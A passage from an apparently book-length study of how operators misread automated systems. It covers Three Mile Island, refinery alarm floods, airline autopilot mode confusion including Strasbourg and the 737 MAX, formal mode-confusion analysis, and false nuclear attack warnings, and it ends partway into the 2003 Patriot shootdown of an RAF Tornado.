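The panel light for the relief valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it, not whether the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found later that year that the operators relied on this light and did not heed other signs that the valve was open. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, for example, but the valve had leaked before the accident and the crew were used to high readings there. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of the control panel.

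About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, an emergency system that pumps water into the reactor's cooling loop. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and within a few minutes the operators began to cut the injection back. They reduced it from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. *Engineering psychology* (Noyes and Stanton, 1997) reports that the operators had 1,600 windows and gauges to scan. A computer printed the alarms on paper, but the printer jammed at one point and ran more than two hours behind events. Several instruments went off their scales because their designers had not expected anyone to use them to follow an accident. The computer printed only question marks for core temperatures above 700°F.

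After more than an hour the main coolant pumps began to shake, because they were moving a mixture of water and steam. The operators switched the pumps off to protect them. Without the pumps the steam separated from the water, and the water level sank below the top of the core. A supervisor who had just arrived then noticed the high temperature beyond the relief valve, and the crew closed a second valve in the same pipe. This stopped the leak two hours and 22 minutes into the accident, after about 32,000 gallons had escaped.

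Even after that, injection remained too low for long periods, and the crew did not restore stable cooling until the evening. Almost all the radioactive iodine that had leaked from the fuel stayed inside the plant.

### Why the level rose as the water ran out

The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer. This normally works because, when the rest of the loop is full, a falling level in the pressurizer means the loop is losing water and a rising level means it has too much.

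This rule fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure drops, water around the core starts to boil, and the steam takes up far more room than the water it came from. The steam pushes water out of the loop and up into the pressurizer, towards the open valve, so the water level in the pressurizer rises while the total amount of water falls.

Water boils at about 650°F at a pressure of 2,200 pounds per square inch, but at about 577°F at 1,300. Water at 585°F is therefore 65 degrees below boiling at the higher pressure, but boils at the lower one without getting any hotter. The operators had temperature and pressure readings and could have worked this out from a standard table, but they were not looking for boiling. Their training had conditioned them to keep the pressurizer at its specified level and to worry about it filling completely, because without its cushion of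 steam a small change in temperature can cause a large swing in pressure. Their written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the plant would keep losing coolant until they closed the second valve.

Another crew had made the same mistake in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection. They were luckier because their reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they closed the second valve after about 20 minutes.

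An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. In January 1978 an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs nuclear plants, also analysed how the level could rise while pressure fell. The President's Commission found that all three had identified the problem more than a year before the accident, but neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC had told the plants what their operators should do. People could understand the problem if they had time, and a page of instructions might have been enough to pass that understanding on.

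### Was the machine hard to understand?

High-pressure injection started because the pressure had fallen below a fixed value. That rule is well inside Michie's human window. The circuit behind the panel light was also simple. Simplifying it further would not have stopped anyone from mistaking a command to close for a closed valve, but a sensor on the valve itself might have.

The operators did what Michie and Johnston wanted operators to be able to do. They checked an automatic decision against other evidence and rejected it for a reason they could have explained. But they misunderstood what the plant was doing, and the evidence meant the opposite of what they thought. The ability to check and reject a machine's decision is a safeguard only when operators understand the plant's condition.

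Rejecting a correct output often leads to nothing worse than a needless shutdown, but here it destroyed the reactor. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the injection. An emergency system that nobody could override would therefore have protected the core better that morning. But one accident cannot settle whether to lock operators out in general, because that decision must also account for the times they are right to override a machine. Even in this accident, people rather than the automation eventually stopped the leak.

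Michie could fairly reply that the injection rule was one of the few things in the control room that were easy to follow. A hundred alarms in no useful order are much closer to what he warned against. An alarm list is rather like Thompson's chess table. Every entry may be correct, but the list contains no explanation of what is happening, and adding entries does not supply one. More data made the crew's task harder because they had to find the few readings that mattered among the rest. Investigators later learned a great deal from the plant's data, including the records from a device that Babcock & Wilcox had installed for the start-up and never removed, but they had months to study the data.

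The accident therefore supports Michie's demand for output that operators can use, but gives less support to his remedy, programs that work by rules people can read. The crew already knew that injection had started because the pressure was low, so a message explaining this would not have helped. They needed a warning, based on the pressure and temperature together, that water was boiling in the core. A computer could have given that warning if it used the right evidence. But a diagnostic program that treated the signal to the relief valve as proof that the valve had shut would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the crew, given readable reasons for it, and probably made them surer of it.

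### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

In April 1979 the NRC instructed plants with similar reactors to leave high-pressure injection running unless certain conditions held. One was that it had run for 20 minutes and the water in the loop was at least 50°F below boiling point. Operators could still override the system, but no longer just because the pressurizer level was high. They did not have to work out what had gone wrong, because the rule specified the evidence they needed before intervening.

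The industry then extended this idea to emergency procedures as a whole. Under the older procedures, operators first decided which accident they were facing, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater, and then followed the instructions for that accident, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. Symptom-based procedures start from the condition of the plant. Operators check things such as whether the nuclear reaction is under control, whether the core is covered and cool, and whether heat can be removed, and they respond to whatever is failing, even if they don't yet know why. France adopted a version called state-based operation, along with fully computerised control rooms. Appell and Chambon (1998), in *Operating procedures and man-machine interface*, date that work to the early 1980s and report that the trend spread to other countries.

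This is almost the reverse of Michie's approach, since it lets operators act safely with less understanding of the particular failure. They still need to know the state of the plant, but they can leave much of the reasoning to the people who wrote the procedure, who had time to think it through and check it. Operators then rely on those people's conclusions much as they might rely on a computer's.

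The procedures can become hard to follow. The National Academies' *Human-System Interface Design*, written in the late 1980s, said that symptom-based procedures "seem to be an improvement" but that operators often complained about their size and complexity. At least one early attempt to computerize the procedures failed because users became disoriented and lost their place.

### New displays and the return of an old one

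The NRC also required every plant to have a safety parameter display, which shows the most important readings in one place so that operators can quickly judge whether the plant is safe. The readings cover the nuclear reaction, the cooling of the core, whether the cooling system is intact, radioactivity, and conditions inside the containment building around the reactor. Plants also added meters that show how far the water is from boiling, so operators don't have to do the calculation that nobody did at Three Mile Island.

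Existing control rooms also had to undergo a design review. At Three Mile Island, local opponents of restarting the undamaged Unit 1 objected to its control room's design. GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980) examined the room from the point of view of the people who worked there and recommended improvements. Thomas Sheridan, a specialist in supervisory control, was one of five witnesses who testified about the review for the plant's owner. Such a review was overdue, since an operator at Unit 2 had complained to his superiors about problems with the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the company had done nothing.

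Some of the new computer displays made things worse. Older control rooms had a wall of lit tiles, one for each alarm, each in a fixed position. In some plants, designers replaced the tiles with an on-screen list of alarms in the order they occurred. The list contained the same information, but operators could no longer recognise a disturbance from the pattern of lights. The National Academies reported that at least one plant abandoned its list and went back to tiles. The old panel had helped operators understand the plant without explaining anything, though its designers had probably never intended this.

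Engineers had also hoped that computers would analyse a disturbance and diagnose its cause. Interest faded when this proved difficult, then revived under the name of artificial intelligence. In the late 1980s the National Academies still considered giving operators useful diagnostic information in an emergency an unsolved problem.

### Milford Haven and the limits on alarms

Chemical works and refineries had the same trouble with alarms. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* says one cause was a control valve that was shut when the control system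 showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not get out, and it eventually flooded the pipework leading to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas, until a pipe broke under the strain.

In the last 11 minutes before the Milford Haven explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Their screens gave them no overview of the process. HSE's full investigation report recommended overview displays that include, where appropriate, a running balance of the material entering and leaving. Such a balance would have been useful in both accidents, since Milford Haven was taking in more than it let out and Three Mile Island was losing more than it took in.

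The operators at Milford Haven erred in the other direction from those in Pennsylvania, trying to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A flood of alarms makes it harder for people to find out what is happening, and they may then keep acting on what they already believe. It does not consistently make them too trusting or too suspicious of automation.

After the explosion, HSE advised plants to limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and said that safety should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm. It also commissioned a survey of other sites, published in 1998. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the survey concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread and preventable. A year later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide that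 gave figures for how many alarms one operator can handle.

| Situation | Acceptable or manageable | Clearly too many |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, long-term average | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes | More than 1 a minute |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 alarms | More than 100 |

Milford Haven's final rate was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes, 25 times the manageable number. The figures are useful because anyone can check a plant's records against them. But a plant could meet the target and still mislead its crew. Ten badly chosen alarms may be no more informative than a hundred, and indicators that aren't alarms can also mislead operators, as a light did at Three Mile Island.

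Engineers usually have to do more than delete useless alarms to get from 250 to ten. They can write software that suppresses an alarm when it is only a consequence of another, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that the operator has just switched off. Operators must then rely on the software to suppress the right alarms, and they may not see which ones it has left out. HPOG's industry briefing note *Alarm handling* also has plants check whether some alarms exist only to prompt an action that should have been automatic. Automating those actions would spare operators some interruptions, but it would also give them less practice and one more automatic system to keep track of, as Bainbridge warned.

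### Evidence that the changes worked

Noyes and Stanton wrote in 1997 that US nuclear power had become far safer since the reviews that followed Three Mile Island, but they gave no data. The National Academies were less confident about the displays. Plants had installed many of them by then, but nobody had drawn useful lessons from the experience, and the panel called for simulator tests with operators who had spent at least 50 to 100 hours using a new system. Outside nuclear power, the 1998 survey shows that many control rooms still had alarm systems that could overwhelm their crews nearly two decades after the accident.

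The accident record makes it likely, but does not prove, that US power reactors have become safer since Three Mile Island. They had run for a little more than 400 reactor-years before the accident (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year), and they have since run for more than 4,000 without another core melting. One accident in 400 reactor-years would suggest about ten in 4,000, but a rate based on a single accident is very uncertain. If the risk had stayed constant all along and produced only one such accident in 4,400 reactor-years, the chance that it would fall in the first 400 is 400/4,400, or about 9%.

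Even if the improvement is real, the record cannot show how much of it came from better displays or alarms, because plants changed their training, equipment, procedures and management during the same years. The case for symptom-based procedures is perhaps the strongest, because they deal directly with the mistake that crews made at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. To measure what each change contributes, researchers have to put crews in a simulator and vary one thing at a time.

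## Automation surprises in the cockpit

Much of the best simulator evidence on misunderstood automation comes from airline pilots. The crew at Three Mile Island misread the plant, but pilots often have a different difficulty. A pilot may know the aircraft's exact altitude and speed without knowing what the autopilot will do next. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. One common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator believes a system is in one mode when it is in another.

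Researchers studied pilots partly because the problem was easy to study at airlines. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) drew on aviation because it was the best documented industry. Many pilots fly the same model of aircraft, they train in simulators that experimenters can use, and American pilots can report their own mistakes to a database run by NASA.

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation at the University of Miami, wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* (1990) that the findings "probably apply equally" to nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing, but offered no test of this. Sarter and Woods provide some support in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), where they report that doctors using automated devices in operating theatres showed similar gaps in their knowledge. Surprises probably arise in the same way in control rooms, because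 operators there also supervise automation with many modes. They probably occur at different rates, though, because a pilot may have seconds to act, whereas a reactor crew is larger and often has more time.

### How a pilot loses track

The flight management system is a computer that can steer an airliner along a programmed route from soon after take-off to landing. Pilots can type in the whole route, or use a panel of knobs to set one target at a time, such as a heading or an altitude. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to change altitude. Pilots have to know how each one controls speed and engine power, and which one is active.

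The system can also change modes without a command from the crew, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or its speed strays outside safe limits. The same action by a pilot may also have different effects at different moments. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. By Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, selecting the new altitude also put the autopilot into open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by losing height. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

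The cockpit displayed the active mode, but only as a short label among many others. In a NASA analysis of the automation that controls climbs and descents, Sherry, Feary and colleagues found that one button and one label covered several different behaviours. Designers had also removed or weakened some older cues, such as moving throttles and changes in engine noise.

Weak feedback does more harm when the pilot's mental model has gaps. Pilots can't watch every label all the time, so they look when they expect a change, and a pilot who does not know that a change is possible has no reason to look. Weak feedback also makes it harder for pilots to discover that their mental model is wrong. A pilot can fly for years with a mistaken idea of the automation if the situation that would expose it never comes up.

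### Asking pilots what surprised them

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was one of the first airliners to replace many dials with screens. Volunteers rated their agreement with 36 statements on a five-point scale. Among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. They were still enthusiastic about the aircraft. Wiener reported that crews' most common questions about the automation were what it was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next.

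Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. They sent 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies, from pilots who had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average. About 67% agreed that the aircraft still surprised them, and about 45% that it had modes they did not understand. Sarter and Woods saw this as basically a repeat of Wiener's result, although the second figure is more than twice Wiener's. Pilots with a complaint may have been more likely to reply.

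The pilots' descriptions are more informative than the percentages. The largest group of complaints concerned vertical navigation, the part of the system that plans climbs and descents. In one case, the computer followed its rules throughout but still surprised the crew. They had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without correcting the figure in the computer. When the time came to descend, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum speed.

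In 1998 a team from San Diego repeated part of Wiener's survey at another large airline. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, 1999) reports 562 usable replies from 2,909 questionnaires. These pilots typically had more than twice as many hours on the aircraft as Wiener's, but their attitudes were closely similar. The more they had used the automation, the more comfortable they were with it, though this does not show that they understood it better. Several admitted that they did not always check the mode labels, and added in the margin that they knew they should.

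### Testing what they knew

Surveys can only reveal gaps that pilots know they have. To find the others, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300 and six were finishing training for it. The researchers built the trip around the problems pilots had described in the survey, and asked questions during quiet moments.

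Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the ordinary tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The results were very different in unusual situations.

| Question or task | Pilots of 20 who got it right unprompted |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode labels during take-off | 5 |
| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
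| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Explain where one type of automatic descent ends | 9 |

Sixteen pilots proposed to abandon the take-off by pulling the throttles back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have pushed them forward again below 64 knots. Four pilots gave the right answer. One of them did so because he thought it was standard procedure, and he would have been as safe on a real runway as the three who understood, even though he did not know what would happen otherwise.

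The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The matching symbols vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The pilots described some of these actions instead of performing them, so a real emergency might have gone better or worse. But the study shows that routine competence is poor evidence that an operator can cope when the automation behaves unusually.

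### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). A320 pilots could set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and display window. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet a minute, so the readings for 3.3 degrees and 3,300 feet a minute differed by little more than a decimal point.

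The two orders have very different results. At 145 knots an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute over the ground, so an angle of 3.3 degrees gives a descent of

14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet a minute.

A descent of 3,300 feet a minute is almost four times as fast as a 3.3-degree descent at the same speed, and makes an angle of about 12.7 degrees. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by RVS, a computer science group at Bielefeld, reports that the aircraft started down at 5,000 feet and hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, about two nautical miles further on. On a 3.3-degree path, it would have lost only 700 feet over that distance and still been at 4,300 feet. At 3,300 feet a minute, the fatal descent took about 43 seconds.

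The arithmetic fits mode confusion very well, but nobody established how the pilots came to order that descent. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the commission said that confusion between the two modes "appeared probable". It thought a fault was very unlikely to have corrupted the selected value, but its conclusion, quoted in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, still allowed for a failure of the control panel. The captain may also have dialled the wrong value without mistaking the mode. *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, a set of student slides by Adenot and Nehme, includes the possibility that he meant to use vertical speed but dialled the digits of the planned angle out of habit.

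None of these versions explains why neither pilot noticed the descent. The commission found that they were concentrating on lining up with the runway. Their screen had a detailed map of the aircraft's horizontal position but nothing similar for its height above the hills. The captain had only 162 hours on the A320, but the month before he had caught an unexplained descent of 5,000 feet a minute and overridden the autopilot.

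An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that many pilots would miss a switch to the wrong descent mode. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked 12 airline pilots to fly simulator approaches by setting the angle of descent. During one approach, the experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 failed to detect the fast descent before the aircraft was well below its intended path.

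The commission wanted the window to show each value in unambiguous units, and the selected target to appear on the main flight display as well. Both changes make it easier for pilots to see what the autopilot is set to do, without requiring them to understand more about how it works.

### Norman's case against blaming automation

Norman argued that poor feedback, not automation itself, is to blame for such accidents. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. As with the slowly leaking tank, automatic corrections masked the problem. The autopilot held the aircraft level by correcting more and more until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

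Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. A first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have mentioned it, and the crew would have looked for the cause. In another incident, an autopilot was also silently compensating for a fuel leak. The flight engineer did not know what was wrong but remarked on a puzzling gauge, which led the crew to look for the cause and find the leak.

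Norman also describes a crash that did not involve automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered, so the silence did not seem strange. The case supports Norman's claim that missing feedback is dangerous whether a person or a machine is flying. Human colleagues do not always provide that feedback, so a machine that imitated them might not help.

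Norman admits that the information was available in all these cases. The autopilots turned the control wheels where anyone could have seen them move. But nothing drew the crews' attention to this, and Norman says designers did not know how to do that well. Sounding an alarm for every correction would overwhelm crews, as the alarms at Three Mile Island overwhelmed the operators. Better feedback also cannot restore manual skill that a pilot has lost, so Bainbridge's objection to automation still holds even if Norman is right about these accidents.

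### A function missing from the manual

Boeing left a function called MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals, so the pilots could hardly have had a correct mental model of it. MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents the sensor was wrong, and MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed against it, then started again seconds later.

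Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because a failure would look like a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for and could stop with the usual two switches. This reasoning resembles the case for symptom-based procedures, and some evidence supports it. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot, they used the switches and landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed.

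The next crew did not recognise the fault, which was much less obvious than the one they had practised. The bad sensor was also setting off a stall warning and making the two pilots' instruments disagree, and the stabiliser kept stopping and starting instead of running continuously.

By the time of the second crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator had told airlines about the danger and the switches. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. When they switched the electric power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crew died. An earlier crew had survived without knowing that MCAS existed. Not knowing about it made the fault harder to recognise, but pilots also needed a clear symptom and a remedy that worked at the speed they were flying.

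### Checking for confusion before anyone flies

In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel published a method for searching for mode confusion. An analyst first describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The analyst then uses the manual and the displays to build a similar model of what the user believes about the machine. A computer starts both models in matching states, feeds them the same events in every possible order, and looks for any point where they disagree.

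The altitude trap that Sarter and Woods describe makes a small example. Here is a simplified model of the machine:

- In a controlled descent, dialling a lower altitude only changes the target.
- Within 200 feet of the target, the machine moves from controlled descent to levelling off.
- While it is levelling off, dialling a lower altitude moves it to open descent.

Suppose the user believes that dialling a lower altitude always just changes the target, and treats levelling off as the last part of a controlled descent. The two models then run together like this:

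| Event | Machine | User's belief | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Controlled descent | Controlled descent | Yes |
| Pilot dials a lower altitude | Controlled descent | Controlled descent | Yes |
| Aircraft comes within 200 feet of the target | Levelling off | Controlled descent | Yes, for the pilot's purposes |
| Pilot dials a lower altitude | Open descent, engines idle | Controlled descent | No |

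The pilot treats two machine states as one. This is safe only if every event that can follow has the same result for the task in both states. Here the same turn of a knob has different results, so treating the states as one is unsafe. A designer can either teach pilots the difference and display it clearly, or remove the third rule from the machine, which would make the pilot's simple belief correct.

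The method also looks for mode changes that the machine allows but the user's model lacks, and for changes that the user expects but the machine will not make. Six of the 20 pilots Sarter and Woods studied wrongly thought that pressing the approach button a second time would cancel the approach mode. If an analyst had used the 737 MAX manual as the user's model, the check should have found a nose-down movement that the manual did not describe.

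This bears on Michie's demand for comprehensible machines, because a user's model can leave out almost everything inside the machine and still pass the check, as long as it never misleads the user about anything the task depends on. Pilots need such simplifications because the logic diagrams for automatic flight run to dozens of pages, and Hutchins and colleagues thought they were probably too complex for even their designers to understand easily.

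However, the check is only as accurate as the two models, and pilots' beliefs often differ from the manual and from one another. It also does not show how often a confusing state will arise or whether the pilot will notice in time. A correct model of the modes would not have revealed that the MCAS sensor was broken unless the analyst had thought to include that failure.

The number of combinations to check can also be a problem. Ten subsystems with five modes each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations, which a computer can search. But some software has no small set of modes to list. A program that has learned from examples, for instance, may turn hundreds of continuously varying readings into a recommendation, and a slight change in any of them might alter the result. With 200 readings and only ten possible values for each, there would be 10²⁰⁰ combinations, too many for a computer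 to search or for anyone to write down what an operator believes about each one. An analyst could still check the simple software around such a program, such as the rules for when it switches itself off, but this would not show whether its recommendations were right.

### How common surprises are, and whether training helps

De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. A typical pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to study why surprises happen. Of the 176 pilots who said how their most recent surprise was discovered, 89% had noticed it themselves. About 90% of the events never put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one caused damage. By these figures,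 a pilot would have a surprise worth reporting about once every three years.

These are probably underestimates, because pilots cannot report a surprise they never noticed or have forgotten. The figure of 89% has the same weakness.

De Boer and Dekker asked whether surprises come from trusting the automation too much or from not understanding it. Only 12% of the pilots blamed too much trust, 19% blamed a lack of knowledge, and 59% said their trust had not changed afterwards. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the main problem is a lack of understanding. But the most common explanation, given by 63%, was that the system had malfunctioned. They counted this as a failure to understand the system, reasoning that aircraft systems are very reliable. That may be right in most cases, but their conclusion depends heavily on overruling what the pilots said. Pilots may also be reluctant to admit complacency.

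There is less evidence on training. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering its target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helped with ordinary slips like this one but much less with the unusual situations, since experienced and new pilots differed greatly on only three of the tasks. After Strasbourg, the Commission of Investigation recommended that airlines avoid pairing two pilots new to an aircraft type, a practice Air Inter had already forbidden.

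De Boer and Dekker quote an American aviation safety group's view that training could be better but had not been able to eliminate such errors. The trade publication AIN (2024) reported that the most common crew errors in recent incident reports were the same as in the past, and that vertical navigation still caused confusion. None of these studies compared the number of surprises before and after a training course, so they don't show how many a better course would prevent. Sarter and Woods recommended that training continue after pilots qualify, because normal flying rarely exposes gaps in their knowledge. They also wanted pilots to learn facts about the automation in the situations where they would need them, because some could recite a fact but not use it when the simulated flight required it.

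## Air defence: false attack warnings and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Most of the automation surprises that de Boer and Dekker collected did no harm, because the pilots noticed them and had time to correct the aircraft. Air defence operators have less room for error. They may have only a minute to decide whether to believe a computer warning that missiles or aircraft are attacking, and people can die if they accept a false warning or reject a true one. False warnings of nuclear attack reached American command posts in 1979 and 1980, and the staff rejected them. In 2003, soldiers operating the Patriot, a US Army air defence missile system, accepted false reports of incoming missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft.

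### How the missile warning system worked

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, ran the missile warning system from inside a mountain in Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Something that fooled one kind of sensor was unlikely to fool the other at the same time.

NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to these posts, so staff there could compare NORAD's results with data that had not passed through its computers.

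US missile warning officers had plenty of practice with false detections, since other sources of heat can look like a missile launch. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported on their investigation in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They counted 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Only four events in those 18 months led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. One was a real Soviet training launch, and another was a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

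### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack because simulated data meant for testing had got into the live warning system. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. The alert ended after six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

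NORAD never established that a technician loaded the wrong tape, although writers often give this as the cause. After four months of tests, its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. The cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines at the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed no launches. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and later a screen at the Pentagon showed another submarine attack. The duty officers conferred and cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds (Borning, 1987, *Computer System Reliability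 and Nuclear War*).

The fault was in a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. To test the lines, it constantly sent messages in the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The messages lacked the standard checks for transmission errors, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Its engineers left the equipment as it was, and the fault recurred on 6 June. Even then the diagnosis was not fully certain. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the defence secretary telling President Carter that the suspected chip did not fail again when tested.

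At least one of the false warnings nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call in the night reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

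### Why the staff did not believe the screens

Hart and Goldwater found that the staff rejected the June warning for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and command posts that should have received the same numbers were receiving different ones.

None of these reasons required anyone to know how the computers worked. The staff compared the output with independent evidence, with what they expected an attack to look like, and with other copies of the same output. They safely rejected it without being able to follow how it was produced. Michie and Johnston had wanted an officer in this position to be able to ask the computer for its evidence. In June 1980, even a perfectly readable analysis program would not have exposed the fault, because the analysis was correct and the chip corrupted the results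 afterwards.

The staff's first step was to have the bomber crews start their engines. This protected the bombers from a possible attack, and SAC could reverse it by ordering the crews to shut the engines down. It carried some risk, because Soviet forces might have noticed the preparations and raised their own readiness.

But this record is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because no attack ever came and an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the staff could have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of false data. This worry applies especially to the second reason, since a real attack might not follow the expected pattern.

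The warnings also came in peacetime. Borning thought that officers would be less ready to blame a computer during a war or a severe crisis, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has made a similar criticism. The same screens and sensors might then have led to a different decision. Independent sensors can also fail to show whether an attack is under way when one of them has detected something real but harmless. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, and NORAD's system reported a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty.

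NORAD afterwards changed the form of its test messages, added error checks, and gave its staff a display of what they were transmitting. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. False reports continued, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from Congress's auditors a few years later, but the changes made it easier for operators to find out that a report was false.

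### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew fired and killed both men on board the Tornado.

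The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types that exist worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

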